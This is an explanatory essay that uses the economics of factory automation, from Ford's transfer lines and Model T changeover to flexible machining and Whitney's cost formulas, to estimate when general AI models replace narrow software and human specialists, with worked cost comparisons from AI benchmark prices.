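# General-purpose and special-purpose machines: what factory automation suggests about how fast AI will replace software and specialists

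## Three ways to get work done: dedicated machines, flexible machines and people

Factory automation is the use of machines for production steps that people would otherwise do by hand. For most of the last century, manufacturers have had three ways to make a part. A special-purpose, or dedicated, machine does one operation or makes one product quickly and at a low cost per piece, but is expensive to convert to other work. A general-purpose, or flexible, machine can do many operations once somebody resets or reprograms it. The third option is a skilled person with ordinary tools. Employers now face a similar choice between software written for one task, general AI models and human specialists. As in factories, the question is when a machine that can do many jobs replaces machines built for one job, and when it replaces people.

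A machine can be flexible enough to beat a fixed machine but not flexible enough to do without a human worker. *Programmable Automation Technologies*, a 1984 study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, noted that the case for a robot depends on what it would replace. A robot's advantage over fixed machinery is that people can reprogram it, while its advantages over a human worker are consistency, endurance and tolerance of hostile surroundings. One welder in Massachusetts taught a robot a dozen short welds by leading it from point to point, and the robot then repeated them on every identical frame. It could store programs for other frames too, but it had no sensors, so if a frame was half an inch out of place, it would have put a useless blob of metal where the joint should have been.

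### One engine block, made three ways

The cylinder block of a V-8 car engine is a heavy iron casting that needs hundreds of holes and surfaces cut to precise sizes. In the late 1970s Ford's engine plant in Windsor, Ontario, did this on transfer lines, which are rows of dedicated machines that pass a part automatically from one fixed operation to the next. Taylor (1979), in *Automotive Manufacturing Assessment System*, followed the blocks through the plant for the US Department of Transportation. At each station the line moved the block into place and clamped it, a cluster of spindles advanced, cut and withdrew, and the clamp released. The cycle took a little over a minute. One oil passage ran the full length of the block and was too deep for a single cut, so successive stations drilled it a bit further from both ends as the block travelled about fifty feet. The plant could make 484,000 engines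 a year. A complete new line for V-8 blocks cost about $20 million.

A computer-controlled machining centre does the job with one machine, while a transfer line uses many. *Future Trends in Factory Automation* (Ayres, 1987) describes it as a milling machine that follows a coded program and changes its own cutting tools. It may hold fifty of them. (Control by coded program is called numerical control, or NC, and usually CNC when the machine has its own computer.) The part stays at one station and the tools come to it. According to WardsAuto's *Tooling Up for Change*, some carmakers have replaced almost all their transfer lines with large arrays of these machines, because engineers can program them for almost any engine. Critics say that all the back-and-forth movement makes the machines less precise and wears them out faster.

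In a job shop, machinists use general machine tools to fill varied orders. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a job shop in Connecticut where ten people made hundreds of different metal parts for aircraft and medical equipment, typically in batches of about 250. Ayres reproduces a list of the steps each part requires: bring the workpiece to the machine, fix it in place, choose and insert the tool, set the speeds, control the cut, put the tools and motions in order, and unload. With more sophisticated equipment, the machinist does fewer of these steps.

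By Ayres's figures, the roughly 600 machining operations on a V-8 block took one minute of labour and cost about $25 in a mass-production plant in 1975. In a job shop, they would have taken skilled machinists 600 minutes and cost at least $2,500. This hundredfold difference in cost holds only when the plant makes hundreds of thousands of blocks, because the price of a $20 million line has to be spread across them.

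### Busy and rigid, or flexible and idle

A transfer line is an automated flow line, in which every part takes the same route past the same equipment. *Flexible Manufacturing Systems*, an MIT lecture (Whitney, 2004), compares flow lines with job shops. A flow line makes heavy use of its equipment because nobody has to reset anything between parts. But the owner ties up a large investment for years in one part or a very limited family of parts, and loses it if demand disappears. A single breakdown can also stop the whole line. The machines in a job shop can process almost any part, but they sit idle during setup, and parts wait in queues between them. Changeover is the work, time and cost of switching a machine from one task to another, and a job shop incurs it repeatedly.

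Machines in a typical job shop spent 6% of all available time cutting metal, against 22% in high-volume plants, according to figures Ayres gives from the trade journal *American Machinist*. Whitney mentions estimates of 5% for job-shop utilisation. Ayres's figures count nights, holidays and unused shifts, so they overstate how idle machines are during a working day, but they also show that flow lines use their equipment "fully" only in comparison with job shops. At Windsor, Taylor found the main lines turning out 65 to 70 units an hour, about 55% of the theoretical maximum. Unbalanced work between stations, unplanned repairs and labour problems accounted for much of the shortfall.

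Dedicated machines were rigid except where their designers had planned for variety. Windsor's engineers could easily change the depth or diameter of a hole, but moving its centre meant a complete new tooling installation, down to the base on which the machine stood. *Automation, Transfer Machinery, and Mass Production in the U.S. Automobile Industry* (2000) describes how carmakers met this problem in the 1950s, when competition over horsepower kept changing their engines and the transfer machines could not accommodate even minor design changes. Two decades later, according to Ayres, American carmakers could not convert their eight-cylinder plants to make six-cylinder engines. Yet the Windsor plant built 40 variations of its one V-8, usually in runs of 50, because its designers had provided for them.

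These plants also still needed people. Taylor calls both Windsor engine plants fully automated, but the site employed 4,334 hourly workers. Some replaced worn drill bits, changing every bit on a typical line at least once a shift. In final assembly, workers started most of the bolts by hand and an air wrench finished them. This is a small example of partial automation, in which a machine does part of a task and a person does or corrects the rest. Unattended running, with nobody watching or ready to step in, is a much stricter standard than "automated".

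### The volume and variety chart

Production engineers often summarise all this in one chart. In Whitney's version, the vertical axis is volume, in parts per hour, and the horizontal axis is variety, the number of different kinds of part. Fixed automation is at the upper left, making very few kinds of part in enormous numbers, and the job shop is at the lower right, making many kinds but few of each. Vendors claimed the region between them for the flexible manufacturing system (FMS), a group of computer-controlled machine tools, linked by automatic handling and scheduled by a computer, that makes a family of parts. Whitney describes an FMS as a computer-controlled job shop with the characteristics of a flow line.

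The Office of Technology Assessment puts rough numbers on the regions, taken from a 1980 study of machine tools:

| | Piece production | Batch production | Mass production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lot size, large complex part | 1–10 | 10–300 | over 200 |
| Lot size, small simple part | 1–300 | 300–15,000 | over 10,000 |
| Typical products | aircraft, large turbines | marine engines, tractors | cars, fasteners, small appliances |
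| Typical machines | hand-operated or stand-alone NC tools | NC tools with automatic part handling, FMS | transfer lines, special machines |

The boundaries vary with the part. Three hundred units is mass production for a large, complicated part but a small order for a simple bracket. The exact boundaries depend on the break-even volume, the yearly quantity at which two ways of doing the same work cost the same per unit.

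Flexible machines are suited to the middle of the chart, so it matters how much work lies there. A popular figure was that 75% of American metalworking parts came from batch production. The Office of Technology Assessment repeats it, but also reports that the engineer who had made it famous no longer knew where it came from, and Whitney puts a similar "fact" in quotation marks. Ayres has a firmer number, which still implies a great deal of batch work: batch and mass production each accounted for about half of US manufacturing by value added in 1977.

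The chart describes a fairly loose tendency. In *The Product/Process Matrix*, De Meyer and Vereecke (1996) tested a similar pattern on 1,703 French manufacturers. The theory predicts a diagonal, with firms that make standardised products using flow processes and firms that make varied products using job shops. The data showed this diagonal, but the standardisation of a firm's products explained only 23% of the variation in its type of process. Across industry averages, it explained 44%. The survey had no reliable data on volume, so it tested only the variety axis. Even so, it suggests that two firms in the same trade can reasonably choose different machines, and De Meyer and Vereecke found that firms off the diagonal could do well with a strategy that suited their position.

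Whitney's lecture *Assembly System Design Issues* (2004) compares three ways to assemble products: fixed automation, manual work and flexible automation. Fixed automation has to be bought in large increments, whatever capacity the buyer needs. Manual work requires more people to produce more, so its cost rises with volume. Flexible automation can grow with demand, but the tools and the equipment that presents parts to the robot are expensive. It is also typically the slowest of the three on small parts. Whitney gives typical times per operation of one to four seconds for fixed machines, three to five for a person and five to ten for a small robot. He counts people's ability to learn and improve as an advantage, though they may be "too innovative" and fail to repeat an operation exactly.

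### A short timeline of the machines

Hand-operated machine tools date from the 1700s, and powered ones from the 1820s. Mass production brought machines built for a single job. *Ingersoll Milling Machine Used at Ford Motor Company Highland Park Plant*, a record from The Henry Ford museum, describes one that milled the tops of Model T engine blocks, loaded 15 at a time. The museum dates its arrival at the plant to December 1912. Carmakers experimented with transfer machines in the 1920s and 1930s and relied on them in engine plants by the 1940s and 1950s. Numerical control grew out of research for the US Air Force and went on sale in 1954. The machining centre followed in 1958, and the first industrial robots appeared between 1959 and 1961. Several firms came up with the flexible manufacturing system (FMS) at about the same time in the mid-1960s. Computer numerical control (CNC) arrived in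 the 1970s, and by the 1980s each machine commonly had its own computer.

### From the factory to AI

The dedicated machine corresponds to narrow software, which is a program or AI model built for one kind of task, such as payroll or reading mammograms. Each run costs very little, but someone has to rewrite or retrain the software before it can do anything else. The flexible machine corresponds to a general model, an AI model that people can instruct to do many kinds of task without rebuilding it. An agent is a general model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The machinist corresponds to the specialist, a person whose job depends on trained skill in one field.

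"Special" means different things in "special-purpose machine" and "specialist". A tax accountant has narrow training, but within tax the accountant deals with missing papers, unusual foreign pensions and clients who have misunderstood the question. This variety puts the accountant in the high-variety corner of the chart, with the job shop. A general model that competes with payroll software has to match the software's low cost and consistency, but to compete with the accountant it has to match the accountant's flexibility within the field, which is often harder.

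The flexible option is also much newer in AI than in metalworking. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) described neural networks as "function-dedicated", meaning tied to the task they perform, with rare and partial exceptions. By that description, nearly all AI belonged with the transfer lines. The description no longer fits the leading models, which can write, program and analyse from plain instructions. Machines can also move from general to special. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2019) points out that computers began as special-purpose machines for ballistics and codebreaking and then became general, and that their processors are now specialising again, partly because deep learning benefits from dedicated chips.

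A general-purpose machine is different from what economists call a general-purpose technology. Vannuccini and Prytkova use the standard definition, from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg in 1995, of a technology that has uses across a wide range of industries, keeps improving, and prompts further innovation in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, but an electric motor that drives one drill on a transfer line is part of a special-purpose machine. The economists' term suits questions about the whole economy, such as whether wages keep up with productivity, which the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) discusses. The factory comparison is about which tool an employer picks for a given piece of work. The "GPT" in ChatGPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", a kind of language model, though The Economist's *The AI boom* remarks that it might well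 stand for "general-purpose technology".

### Where software differs from machine tools

The clearest difference between factory machines and software is the cost of copying them. Each V-8 engine has two cylinder heads, so Windsor had to buy and install two identical lines to machine them. Another copy of a program or a model costs almost nothing, although running it still takes computing power.

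Machine tools also changed slowly. Taylor reports that carmakers assumed a ten-year life for their major tooling and needed three to five years to prepare for a new engine. General AI models improve within months, often without the buyer needing new equipment, so an employer's accurate judgement of what they cannot do may be out of date before the employer has finished acting on it.

A general model can also write narrow software. A machining centre could cut parts for a transfer line, but people had to design the line, and Ayres estimates that designing a car engine plant takes engineers about 60,000 hours. An employer who brings in a general model may therefore end up with more dedicated programs than before, some written by the model.

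## Cost per unit and the volume of work

A manufacturer pays some costs once, before production starts, and others with every unit, so the cost per unit depends on how many units the plant makes. In *Economic Analysis of Assembly Systems* (2004), Whitney gives separate formulas for the cost of assembling one unit by hand, with fixed automation and with flexible automation. The formulas leave a lot out, but they are simple enough to work through on paper to find the volumes at which each method is cheapest. With small changes, they also work for software.

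### Whitney's three formulas

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Whitney's example |
|---|---|---|
| Q | units made per year | varies |
| N | parts in each unit | 10 |
| T | seconds to assemble one part | 5 |
| L | labour cost per hour | $15 |
| f | share of an investment charged to each year | 0.38 |
| S | price of one station of a fixed machine | $50,000 |
| K | price of one tool for a flexible machine | $10,000 |
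| w | workers needed per flexible machine | 0.25 |
| M | price of one flexible machine | an assumption, discussed below |

Start with people. A year of one shift is 2,000 hours, or 7.2 million seconds. Each unit takes T × N seconds, so the plant needs T N Q / 7,200,000 people, and each costs 2,000 × L a year. Multiply the two, divide by Q to get the cost of one unit, and Q cancels:

Manual cost per unit = T N L / 3,600

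So manual work costs the same per unit whether the plant makes a thousand units or a million.

A fixed machine has one station for each part, so the owner buys N stations at S each and charges the fraction f of that sum to each year's output:

Fixed cost per unit = f N S / Q

Whitney assumes that this machine needs no workers. All of its cost is investment, so doubling the volume halves the cost of a unit.

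Flexible automation is a mixture. One flexible machine can assemble several different parts, so the number of machines depends on the amount of work, as it does with people: T N Q / 7,200,000 machines at M each. But every part still needs its own tool, which adds N tools at K each. Each machine also takes up a fraction w of a worker. Adding the three costs and dividing by Q gives:

Flexible cost per unit = f M T N / 7,200,000 + f K N / Q + w T N L / 3,600

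Like wages, the first and last terms stay the same at any volume. Only the middle term, for the tools, shrinks as volume grows. The first term multiplies the machine's price by its time per part, which Whitney calls the "price-time product", so a machine at half the price can take twice as long per part without raising the capital cost of a unit.

The factor f works like the yearly payment on a mortgage of one dollar. If a company wants its money back over H years with a yearly return r, then

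f = r (1 + r)^H / ((1 + r)^H − 1)

Whitney gives returns of 15% to 35% and time horizons of two to five years or more. A patient company that wants a 15% return over five years would use an f of about 0.30, and an impatient one that wants 35% over two years would use about 0.78. The example's f of 0.38 is consistent with, for instance, a 26% return over five years.

### The factory example

With Whitney's values, manual assembly costs 5 × 10 × 15 / 3,600, or about $0.21 a unit. The ten stations of a fixed machine cost $500,000, or $190,000 a year. That is $1.90 a unit at 100,000 units a year and $0.38 at 500,000. The fixed machine costs less per unit than manual assembly above about 912,000 units a year.

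These figures assume that a plant can pay for only the part of a worker's time it uses. At 100,000 units the work takes only 0.7 of one person's time, and a plant that had to pay for all of that person's time would spend $0.30 a unit.

For flexible automation, the tools cost $38,000 a year and the attending workers about 5 cents a unit. The machine price M is an assumption, because Whitney's listed values do not include one. Suppose it is $50,000, the same as one station of the fixed machine. Flexible assembly then costs about 18 cents a unit plus a share of the tools. It beats the fixed machine below about 826,000 units a year, and it beats people above about 1.56 million. No volume meets both conditions, so flexible automation is never the cheapest of the three. At lower prices this changes:

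| Price of one flexible machine | Flexible automation is cheapest between |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | never |
| $40,000 | 750,000 and 964,000 units a year |
| $30,000 | 493,000 and 1.16 million |
| $20,000 | 367,000 and 1.45 million |

The band opens once M falls below about $43,400. A fall in M from $100,000 to $50,000 would not change which method is cheapest at any volume. A further fall of 13% would open the band, and by $20,000 it would be more than a million units wide. A manufacturer who judged the machine by how much work it already did would have almost no warning of this change.

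The robot's speed matters as much as its price. The example assumes that the robot and the person each take five seconds per part, which favors the robot. Elsewhere, Whitney gives five seconds as the fastest time for a small robot and the slowest for a person. If the robot takes ten seconds, it costs more than manual assembly at every volume, even at a price of $20,000.

Price cuts also run out of effect. If the flexible machine were free, people would still be cheaper below about 243,000 units a year, because somebody has to buy the tools, and the fixed machine would still win above about 2.9 million, because the flexible machines need attendants. (The highest volumes are rough. At five seconds a part, one shift can produce at most 1.44 million units, and beyond that the plant needs a second.)

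The choice of f moves all of these boundaries. For the same machine, wage and product, the fixed machine becomes cheaper than manual work at about 716,000 units a year with the patient company's f of 0.30, and at about 1.86 million with the impatient company's 0.78. Whitney lists two criticisms of such methods, that the target return is arbitrary and that people can game the calculations. He quotes engineers who "just fill out a form" and wait for a yes or no. He also notes that labour is often a fixed cost in practice, because contracts prevent a company from laying people off whenever business is slow. In that case, the cost of a handmade unit also rises when orders fall.

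### Useful before it is cheapest

The formulas cover one product, made at a steady volume for as long as the investment lasts. Many manufacturers did not have such a product, which is why some bought flexible machines while they were still more expensive. For *Flexible Assembly*, Sprovieri (2002) interviewed companies that build assembly machines. One executive said that a flexible machine cost 15% or 20% more than a dedicated one, but that the customer then bought one machine instead of two or three. If a flexible machine costs 20% more and three products share the cost equally, each product's share is 40% of the price of a dedicated machine.

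Another builder described a customer who expected high volume but bought a flexible system first because the design was not settled. When the designers found they had to add components, the builder attached another module, and later included it in the dedicated system that replaced the flexible one. The same builder recommended dedicated machines for volumes of at least 5 million units a year, or for products likely to sell for at least five years. These are rules of thumb from people who sell the equipment, but the sequence makes sense because a manufacturer can use a flexible machine to find out what the dedicated machine should do.

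Owners can also buy flexibility ahead of demand. *Developments in Manufacturing Technology and Economic Evaluation Models* (Fine, 1989) describes a Matsushita plant in Osaka with a robotic line of more than 100 stations. The line could run nearly 24 hours a day and make any mix of 200 video recorder models. In August 1988 the plant had spare capacity. Matsushita had already paid for the line, so extra recorders cost little to make, and the company could set very low prices against any new competitor.

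Wide use of a flexible machine is weak evidence that it is the cheapest way to do any particular steady job. Likewise, a flexible machine that has not yet taken over any steady work may still need only a modest price cut to take over a great deal of it.

### The same calculation for AI

An employer who wants a task done many times a year can pay for narrow software, a general model or a person. Let Q now be the number of tasks per year:

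Narrow software: cost per task = f B / Q + c

General model: cost per task = f A / Q + g

Person: cost per task = t W / 3,600

B is the cost of building the narrow software, and A is the much smaller cost of setting up a general model, which is mostly the cost of writing and testing instructions. Each task costs c to run on the narrow software and g on the general model. A person takes t seconds per task and costs W an hour. Each option also needs a term for checking and correcting the work, which can be larger than all the other costs combined. Leaving that term out, if the narrow software is cheaper to run than the general model, it becomes cheaper overall above (B − A) / (g − c) tasks.

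Whitney's M drops out because the employer usually rents the general model by the token. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and developers bill for them by the million. The running cost g is therefore the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task uses, which corresponds to the price-time product. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive per task if it uses many tokens, just as a cheap robot can be if it is slow.

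The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) compares general language models with "decision models", which can only choose from a fixed set of options and give a probability for each. Decision models can handle many subjects, but the form of their answers is narrow. Part of the test uses 1,500 résumés, receipts, invoices and research papers, with five decisions to make about each and ten facts to extract from it. Averaged over all the tests, a million tasks cost $102 with a leading decision model, Drex Max v1.1, and $1,530 with GPT-6 Luna, a cheap general model from OpenAI. They cost $6,240 with Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's equivalent.

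Suppose a company has documents of this kind to process. The remaining numbers are assumptions. A clerk needs two minutes per document and costs $25 an hour, or $0.83 per document. Setting up the general model costs $1,000 a year. Building, training and connecting a narrow model costs $20,000 a year, which corresponds to a project of about $53,000 at Whitney's f of 0.38.

| Documents a year | Person | General model (GPT-6 Luna) | Narrow model (at Drex Max's running cost) |
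|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.83 | $1.00 | $20.00 |
| 100,000 | $0.83 | $0.012 | $0.20 |
| 1 million | $0.83 | $0.0025 | $0.020 |
| 10 million | $0.83 | $0.0016 | $0.0021 |
| 100 million | $0.83 | $0.0015 | $0.0003 |

The general model is cheapest from about 1,200 documents a year to about 13.3 million. The top of that range is about 11,000 times the bottom, compared with four times for the flexible machine in the factory example with a $20,000 machine. The range is wider here because the general model needs almost nothing like the tools a flexible machine needs for each part, and its running cost per document is less than a five-hundredth of the clerk's.

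The lower limit is fairly reliable because it depends mainly on the wage and the set-up cost, but the upper limit is much less so. It drops to about 3.1 million if Haiku replaces Luna. The running costs are also averages over all the tests, and the documents are longer than most of the other material. At its list price, Drex Max would cost about $270 per million documents. If the general model's cost rises in proportion, the upper limit falls to about 5 million. If a vendor already sells a decision model that fits the company's documents, the company has nothing to build, and the narrow model is cheaper to run from the first document.

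Narrow software is no longer a clear win in that last case once errors are counted. Drex Max got all 15 answers right on 63% of the documents, against 86% for Luna and 92% for Haiku. For every million documents, each extra percentage point that the clerk has to redo costs $8,300, more than the whole bill for Haiku.

The decision models are also far faster. Drex Max took 0.275 seconds per task, while Luna took 11.34. In a factory that difference would be decisive, because a slow machine ties up the owner's capital. But a company that rents a model can process a thousand documents at once, so speed is worth paying for only when a person or another process is waiting for the answer.

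### Cheap and expensive general models

The general models in the example so far have been cheap. The most capable ones cost far more. Artificial Analysis reports both the score and the average cost per task for models on its Intelligence Index, a set of tests that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. The figures for the first three models in this table come from its *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), and those for the last come from its page on *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The right-hand column shows how much time the same money buys from a person who costs $60 an hour.

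| Model, at its highest effort setting | Score | Cost per task | Same money in a person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember (Meta) | 36 | $0.14 | 8 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 36 | $0.41 | 25 seconds |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 44 | $6.95 | 7 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 65 | $26.54 | 27 minutes |

A task costs about 190 times as much with Fable 5.2 as with Muse Ember. Fable's list prices are 80 times Ember's ($8 versus $0.10 per million input tokens, and $40 versus $0.50 for output), so the rest of the gap must come from the number of tokens. Fable produced 275 million output tokens on the whole index, while the median for comparable models was 72.8 million. Ember also costs less per task than Haiku, even though their standard input and output prices are identical, because Ember uses roughly a third as many output tokens and Meta charges 60% less for input that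 the system has stored from an earlier step.

The benefit of using a more expensive model depends on the task. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents Ember as a model for the work "agents repeat all day", such as routing requests and extracting data from long documents. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of professional work, Ember scored 68.1%, level with Muse Wonder, which costs about fifty times as much per task on the index. Fable 5.2 scored 76.4% on that test, but its lead over Ember was much larger on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Fable scored 65.2% and Ember 40.9%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends Fable for long and difficult tasks but thinks that for most purposes it will not be appreciably better than Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5.

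Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is another cheap alternative to Opus 5.5. Its weights are open, so anyone can download and run it. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that Ergo completed its coding tasks about 3.5 times as fast as Opus 5.5 at a tenth of the cost, averaging $1.41 a task. Ergo passed 65.4% of the tasks and Opus 85.3%. Dividing cost by pass rate gives about $2.16 per success for Ergo and $16.50 for Opus, so Ergo keeps most of its cost advantage if failures cost nothing. But Opus becomes cheaper if finding and repairing a failed task costs more than about $64, and an hour of a software engineer's time could easily cost that much.

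Amazon (2026) ran these tests itself, though some of the results it published are unfavorable to Ergo. On a set of very long tasks, Ergo passed 20.5%, compared with 60.1% for Opus 5.5 and 72.6% for Fable 5.2. Fable, the most expensive of the three, did worse than Opus on the ordinary coding tasks.

Bien found a narrower price gap in a small independent trial, reported in *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*. Both models turned the same podcast transcript into titles, a summary and verified links. The job cost between $0.21 and $0.35 with Ergo and $1.04 with Opus 5.5, and took about 3.7 minutes with each. Opus found 32 working links to Ergo's 20, and asked before including a personal detail about the guest. Bien thought the better result was worth the higher price. This was one run of one job, but it shows that a price ratio of ten to one on one company's coding tasks can be as low as three to one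 on other work.

### Does generality cost something on every task?

A hospital that uses a general model to sort invoices pays each time to run a network that can also write sonnets and Python. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue that this uses more energy than necessary. When generative AI was at the prototype stage, developers used most of the energy in training, which happens once. With heavy use, most of it goes into running the models, which continues for as long as people use them, and models that reason at length multiply the computing needed per question. The paper proposes "societies" of small models, each trained for one field on material derived from structured knowledge, such as a medical database of linked facts. A light general model would split up each question and send the pieces to the right specialists. Since only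 the relevant models would run, the researchers expect the energy per question to be orders of magnitude lower, and some of the models to fit on a phone.

In terms of the formula, this is a plan to get a very small c by paying B once for each field. Somebody has to assemble the structured knowledge, generate the training material and keep both up to date. That is worth doing in fields with enough questions to spread the cost, but not for the many tasks that come up a few hundred times a year, which would presumably still go to a general model.

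The decision models partly support the idea that narrow models are cheap to run, but the savings vary widely. The cheapest costs $14 per million tasks and the most expensive $859, which is more than half what GPT-6 Luna costs. GLiDE v1.2 costs nearly eight times as much per task as Drex Max, although its list price is only a third higher, because its developer charges for the whole document again with every question.

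Sending the hard cases to a bigger model does not always save money either. Suppose a company runs a million documents through Drex Max and sends the 40% with the least certain answers to Claude Haiku. That costs about $2,600, compared with $6,240 for using Haiku on everything and $1,530 for using Luna on everything. To spend less than it would with Luna, the company could send Haiku no more than about 23% of the documents.

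Muse Ember is a general model that is cheap because it is small and uses few tokens, so the argument is weak where it assumes that general models must be large. The tradeoff is that Ember answered only 21.1% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, the lowest score among the similarly capable models compared, mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them. This may not matter much for many office tasks, since the employer can give the model the relevant facts.

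Defenders of general models can also reply that the models' prices keep falling. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched the score of its Claude Fable 5, released only weeks earlier, at a 26% lower cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). Artificial Analysis reported that by early September Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61 at $0.55 a task, when other models with that score cost between $0.94 and $1.23. The firm revised its index in October, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table. In November Anthropic cut Fable's token prices by 20%, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

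The price of a given level of AI ability falls over time, but the price of using the best available model may rise. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it cut the price of stored input by 75%, yet Artificial Analysis found that a task cost 20% more than with Fable 5. An employer who always wants the newest model may therefore never get the steadily cheaper work available to one who is satisfied with last year's quality.

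Falling prices raise the volume of work at which narrow software pays for itself. In the document example, halving Luna's running cost raises that volume from 13.3 million documents a year to about 28.7 million. Cheaper chips also lower the running cost of narrow models, but this barely offsets the increase. If both running costs halve, the volume still doubles to about 26.6 million, because the company saves half as much per document and has the same building cost to recover.

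The other reply is that many customers share the cost of building a general model. If a developer spends $1 billion on a general model that then performs a trillion tasks, the building cost is a tenth of a cent per task. The company in the example, with 100,000 documents a year, would have to pay 20 cents per document to build its own narrow model. Customers in different industries could never share the cost of a transfer line this way, because they could not all use the same line. Amazon takes this sharing further with Ergo by charging no licence fee to run or modify it, so a company that hosts the model pays only for the computing.

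This reply is strong for an employer choosing a tool today, but it relies on prices, which Whitney reminds engineers are different from costs. Like Matsushita, a developer that has already paid for training and computers can sell additional work very cheaply for a while. Whether it can do so permanently depends on whether the income also has to pay for the next model. The token price also leaves out some of what concerns Belova and colleagues, such as the strain on local power grids and water supplies.

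Open weights also help narrow models, since a company can train a model like Ergo further on its own data instead of building one from nothing. If that head start, together with code written by a general model, cut the yearly charge for the narrow model in the document example from $20,000 to $2,000, the narrow model would become cheaper at about 700,000 documents a year instead of 13.3 million. Progress in general models therefore raises the threshold by making them cheaper to run and lowers it by making narrow models cheaper to build.

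## The cost of changing from one task to another

Whitney's formulas assume that the work stays the same for the life of the investment. When the work changes, the machine's owner pays for new tools, the labour of fitting and testing them, and the output lost while the machine is idle. If these costs total C dollars and the machine makes R units before the next change, each unit costs an extra C/R dollars. A plant can therefore afford a very expensive changeover if it makes a million units between changes, but not if it makes fifty.

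Suppose a machine runs 2,000 hours a year and switches between two products 50 times. If each switch takes four hours, the machine loses 10% of its capacity, and if each takes ten minutes, it loses 0.4%. The owner could switch less often, but would then have to make several weeks' supply of each product at a time and store it. Fine describes a model of this tradeoff by Karmarkar and Kekre. In the model, one large flexible machine costs less than two small dedicated ones, but it loses capacity to changeovers and ties up money in stock, so either choice can be cheaper overall.

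### Ford's change from the Model T to the Model A

Ford built the Model T for almost nineteen years, in plants full of machines dedicated to its parts. The Model A, which replaced it in 1927, used none of those parts. According to the museum and library Hagley, Ford stopped making the Model T on 27 May, retooled its plants, and began making the Model A on 20 October, just under five months later. *Ford Model A Tudor on Assembly Line, Ford Rouge Plant*, a museum record from The Henry Ford, describes six months of idle workers and factories, while a heritage page from Ford itself describes a three-month shutdown. These figures may differ because a company with many plants does not stop or restart them all on the same day.

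Time magazine estimated the cost from accounts that Ford had filed in Massachusetts. The company's surplus fell from about $655 million at the end of 1927 to $583 million a year later, a loss of $72 million. This figure leaves out the profits that the Model T might still have earned, and it covers only 1928, not the months in 1927 when the plants were idle. *Henry and the A model* (ford2go, 2012), a forum post about a Popular Science article of March 1928, gives a higher figure second-hand. Henry Ford reportedly said that the company had $100 million less in the bank than when the project began.

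Ford went on to sell nearly five million Model As, so even at $100 million the changeover cost little more than $20 a car, which was affordable. But Ford had to pay for it up front, during months when it had no new car to sell and its competitors did.

Chevrolet made more cars than Ford in 1928. The shutdown was only part of the reason, since Ford's sales were already falling. Baudin (2014) describes the dedicated machines at Ford's River Rouge plant as both the strength and the weakness of its system. William Knudsen, who had worked for Ford before running production at Chevrolet, developed "Flexible Mass Production", which let Chevrolet change its model every year. David Hounshell's history *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984) attributes the difference partly to tools. Chevrolet used standard machine tools that its engineers could refit, while Ford had machines built for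 single operations.

### From transfer lines to machining centres

The transfer lines in 1950s engine plants had the same weakness as Ford's machines whenever an engine's design changed. A plant can also end up with the wrong line when no design has changed. *How should a manager of facilities planning anticipate demand and make decisions*, a Columbia CaseWorks teaching case, describes a Detroit motor company with one engine line on overtime and another running at 40% of capacity. Neither line can do the other's work, so the company pays for both overtime and idle machines.

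On a CNC machining centre, an engineer can move a hole by changing coordinates in the program, though the part may still need a new clamp or cutting tool. In Control Global's *Automotive Forum*, a trade report, a speaker named Jewell says a flexible system costs more to install but allows changes "in minutes, not hours". This presumably refers to changes between products the system already handles. Preparing for an entirely new engine takes much longer.

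A flexible line is worth its extra price only if a change is likely enough. Suppose a dedicated line costs $20 million and a flexible one costs 20% more, the upper end of what the assembly-machine builders in Sprovieri's article quoted. If the engine changes, replacing the dedicated line costs another $20 million, while adapting the flexible line costs $2 million for fixtures and programs. If the probability of one change is q, the expected costs in millions of dollars are 20 + 20q for the dedicated line and 24 + 2q for the flexible one, so the flexible line is cheaper if q is above 22%. This calculation counts a dollar spent later the same as a dollar spent now. If the change comes after five years and the company wants a 15% annual return on its money, the threshold doubles to about 45%.

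Hutchinson and Holland, whose work Fine summarises, got similar results for a stream of products when they compared transfer lines with flexible manufacturing systems in 192 simulation runs. The flexible systems cost more to run, but their owner could add capacity gradually and convert it to new products. The flexible systems' advantage grew when new products arrived faster, and shrank when interest rates were higher or each part sold in larger volumes.

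Some comparisons favour flexible machines because they leave out the cost of changeovers. In *A Comparison between Dedicated and Flexible Manufacturing Systems*, Khan, Naeem and Khan (2021) calculated that flexible cells made two sample products for about 13% less than dedicated lines. Their model treats the flexible system's setup costs as negligible, so part of the saving comes from that assumption.

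### Buying capacity before demand is known

Fine and Freund (1990), in *Optimal Investment in Product-Flexible Manufacturing Capacity*, split the investment decision into two stages. In the first, a firm buys capacity without knowing what customers will want. Some of it can make only one product, and some can make any of them but costs more. In the second stage the firm learns the demand and chooses what to make, within the limits of what it has bought. For two products, A and B, the firm chooses the capacities K to maximise

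expected profit from the best production plan − (p_A K_A + p_B K_B + p_F K_F)

where each p is a price per unit of capacity and F stands for flexible. The flexible capacity works like a financial option, since the firm pays in advance for a choice that it may not need.

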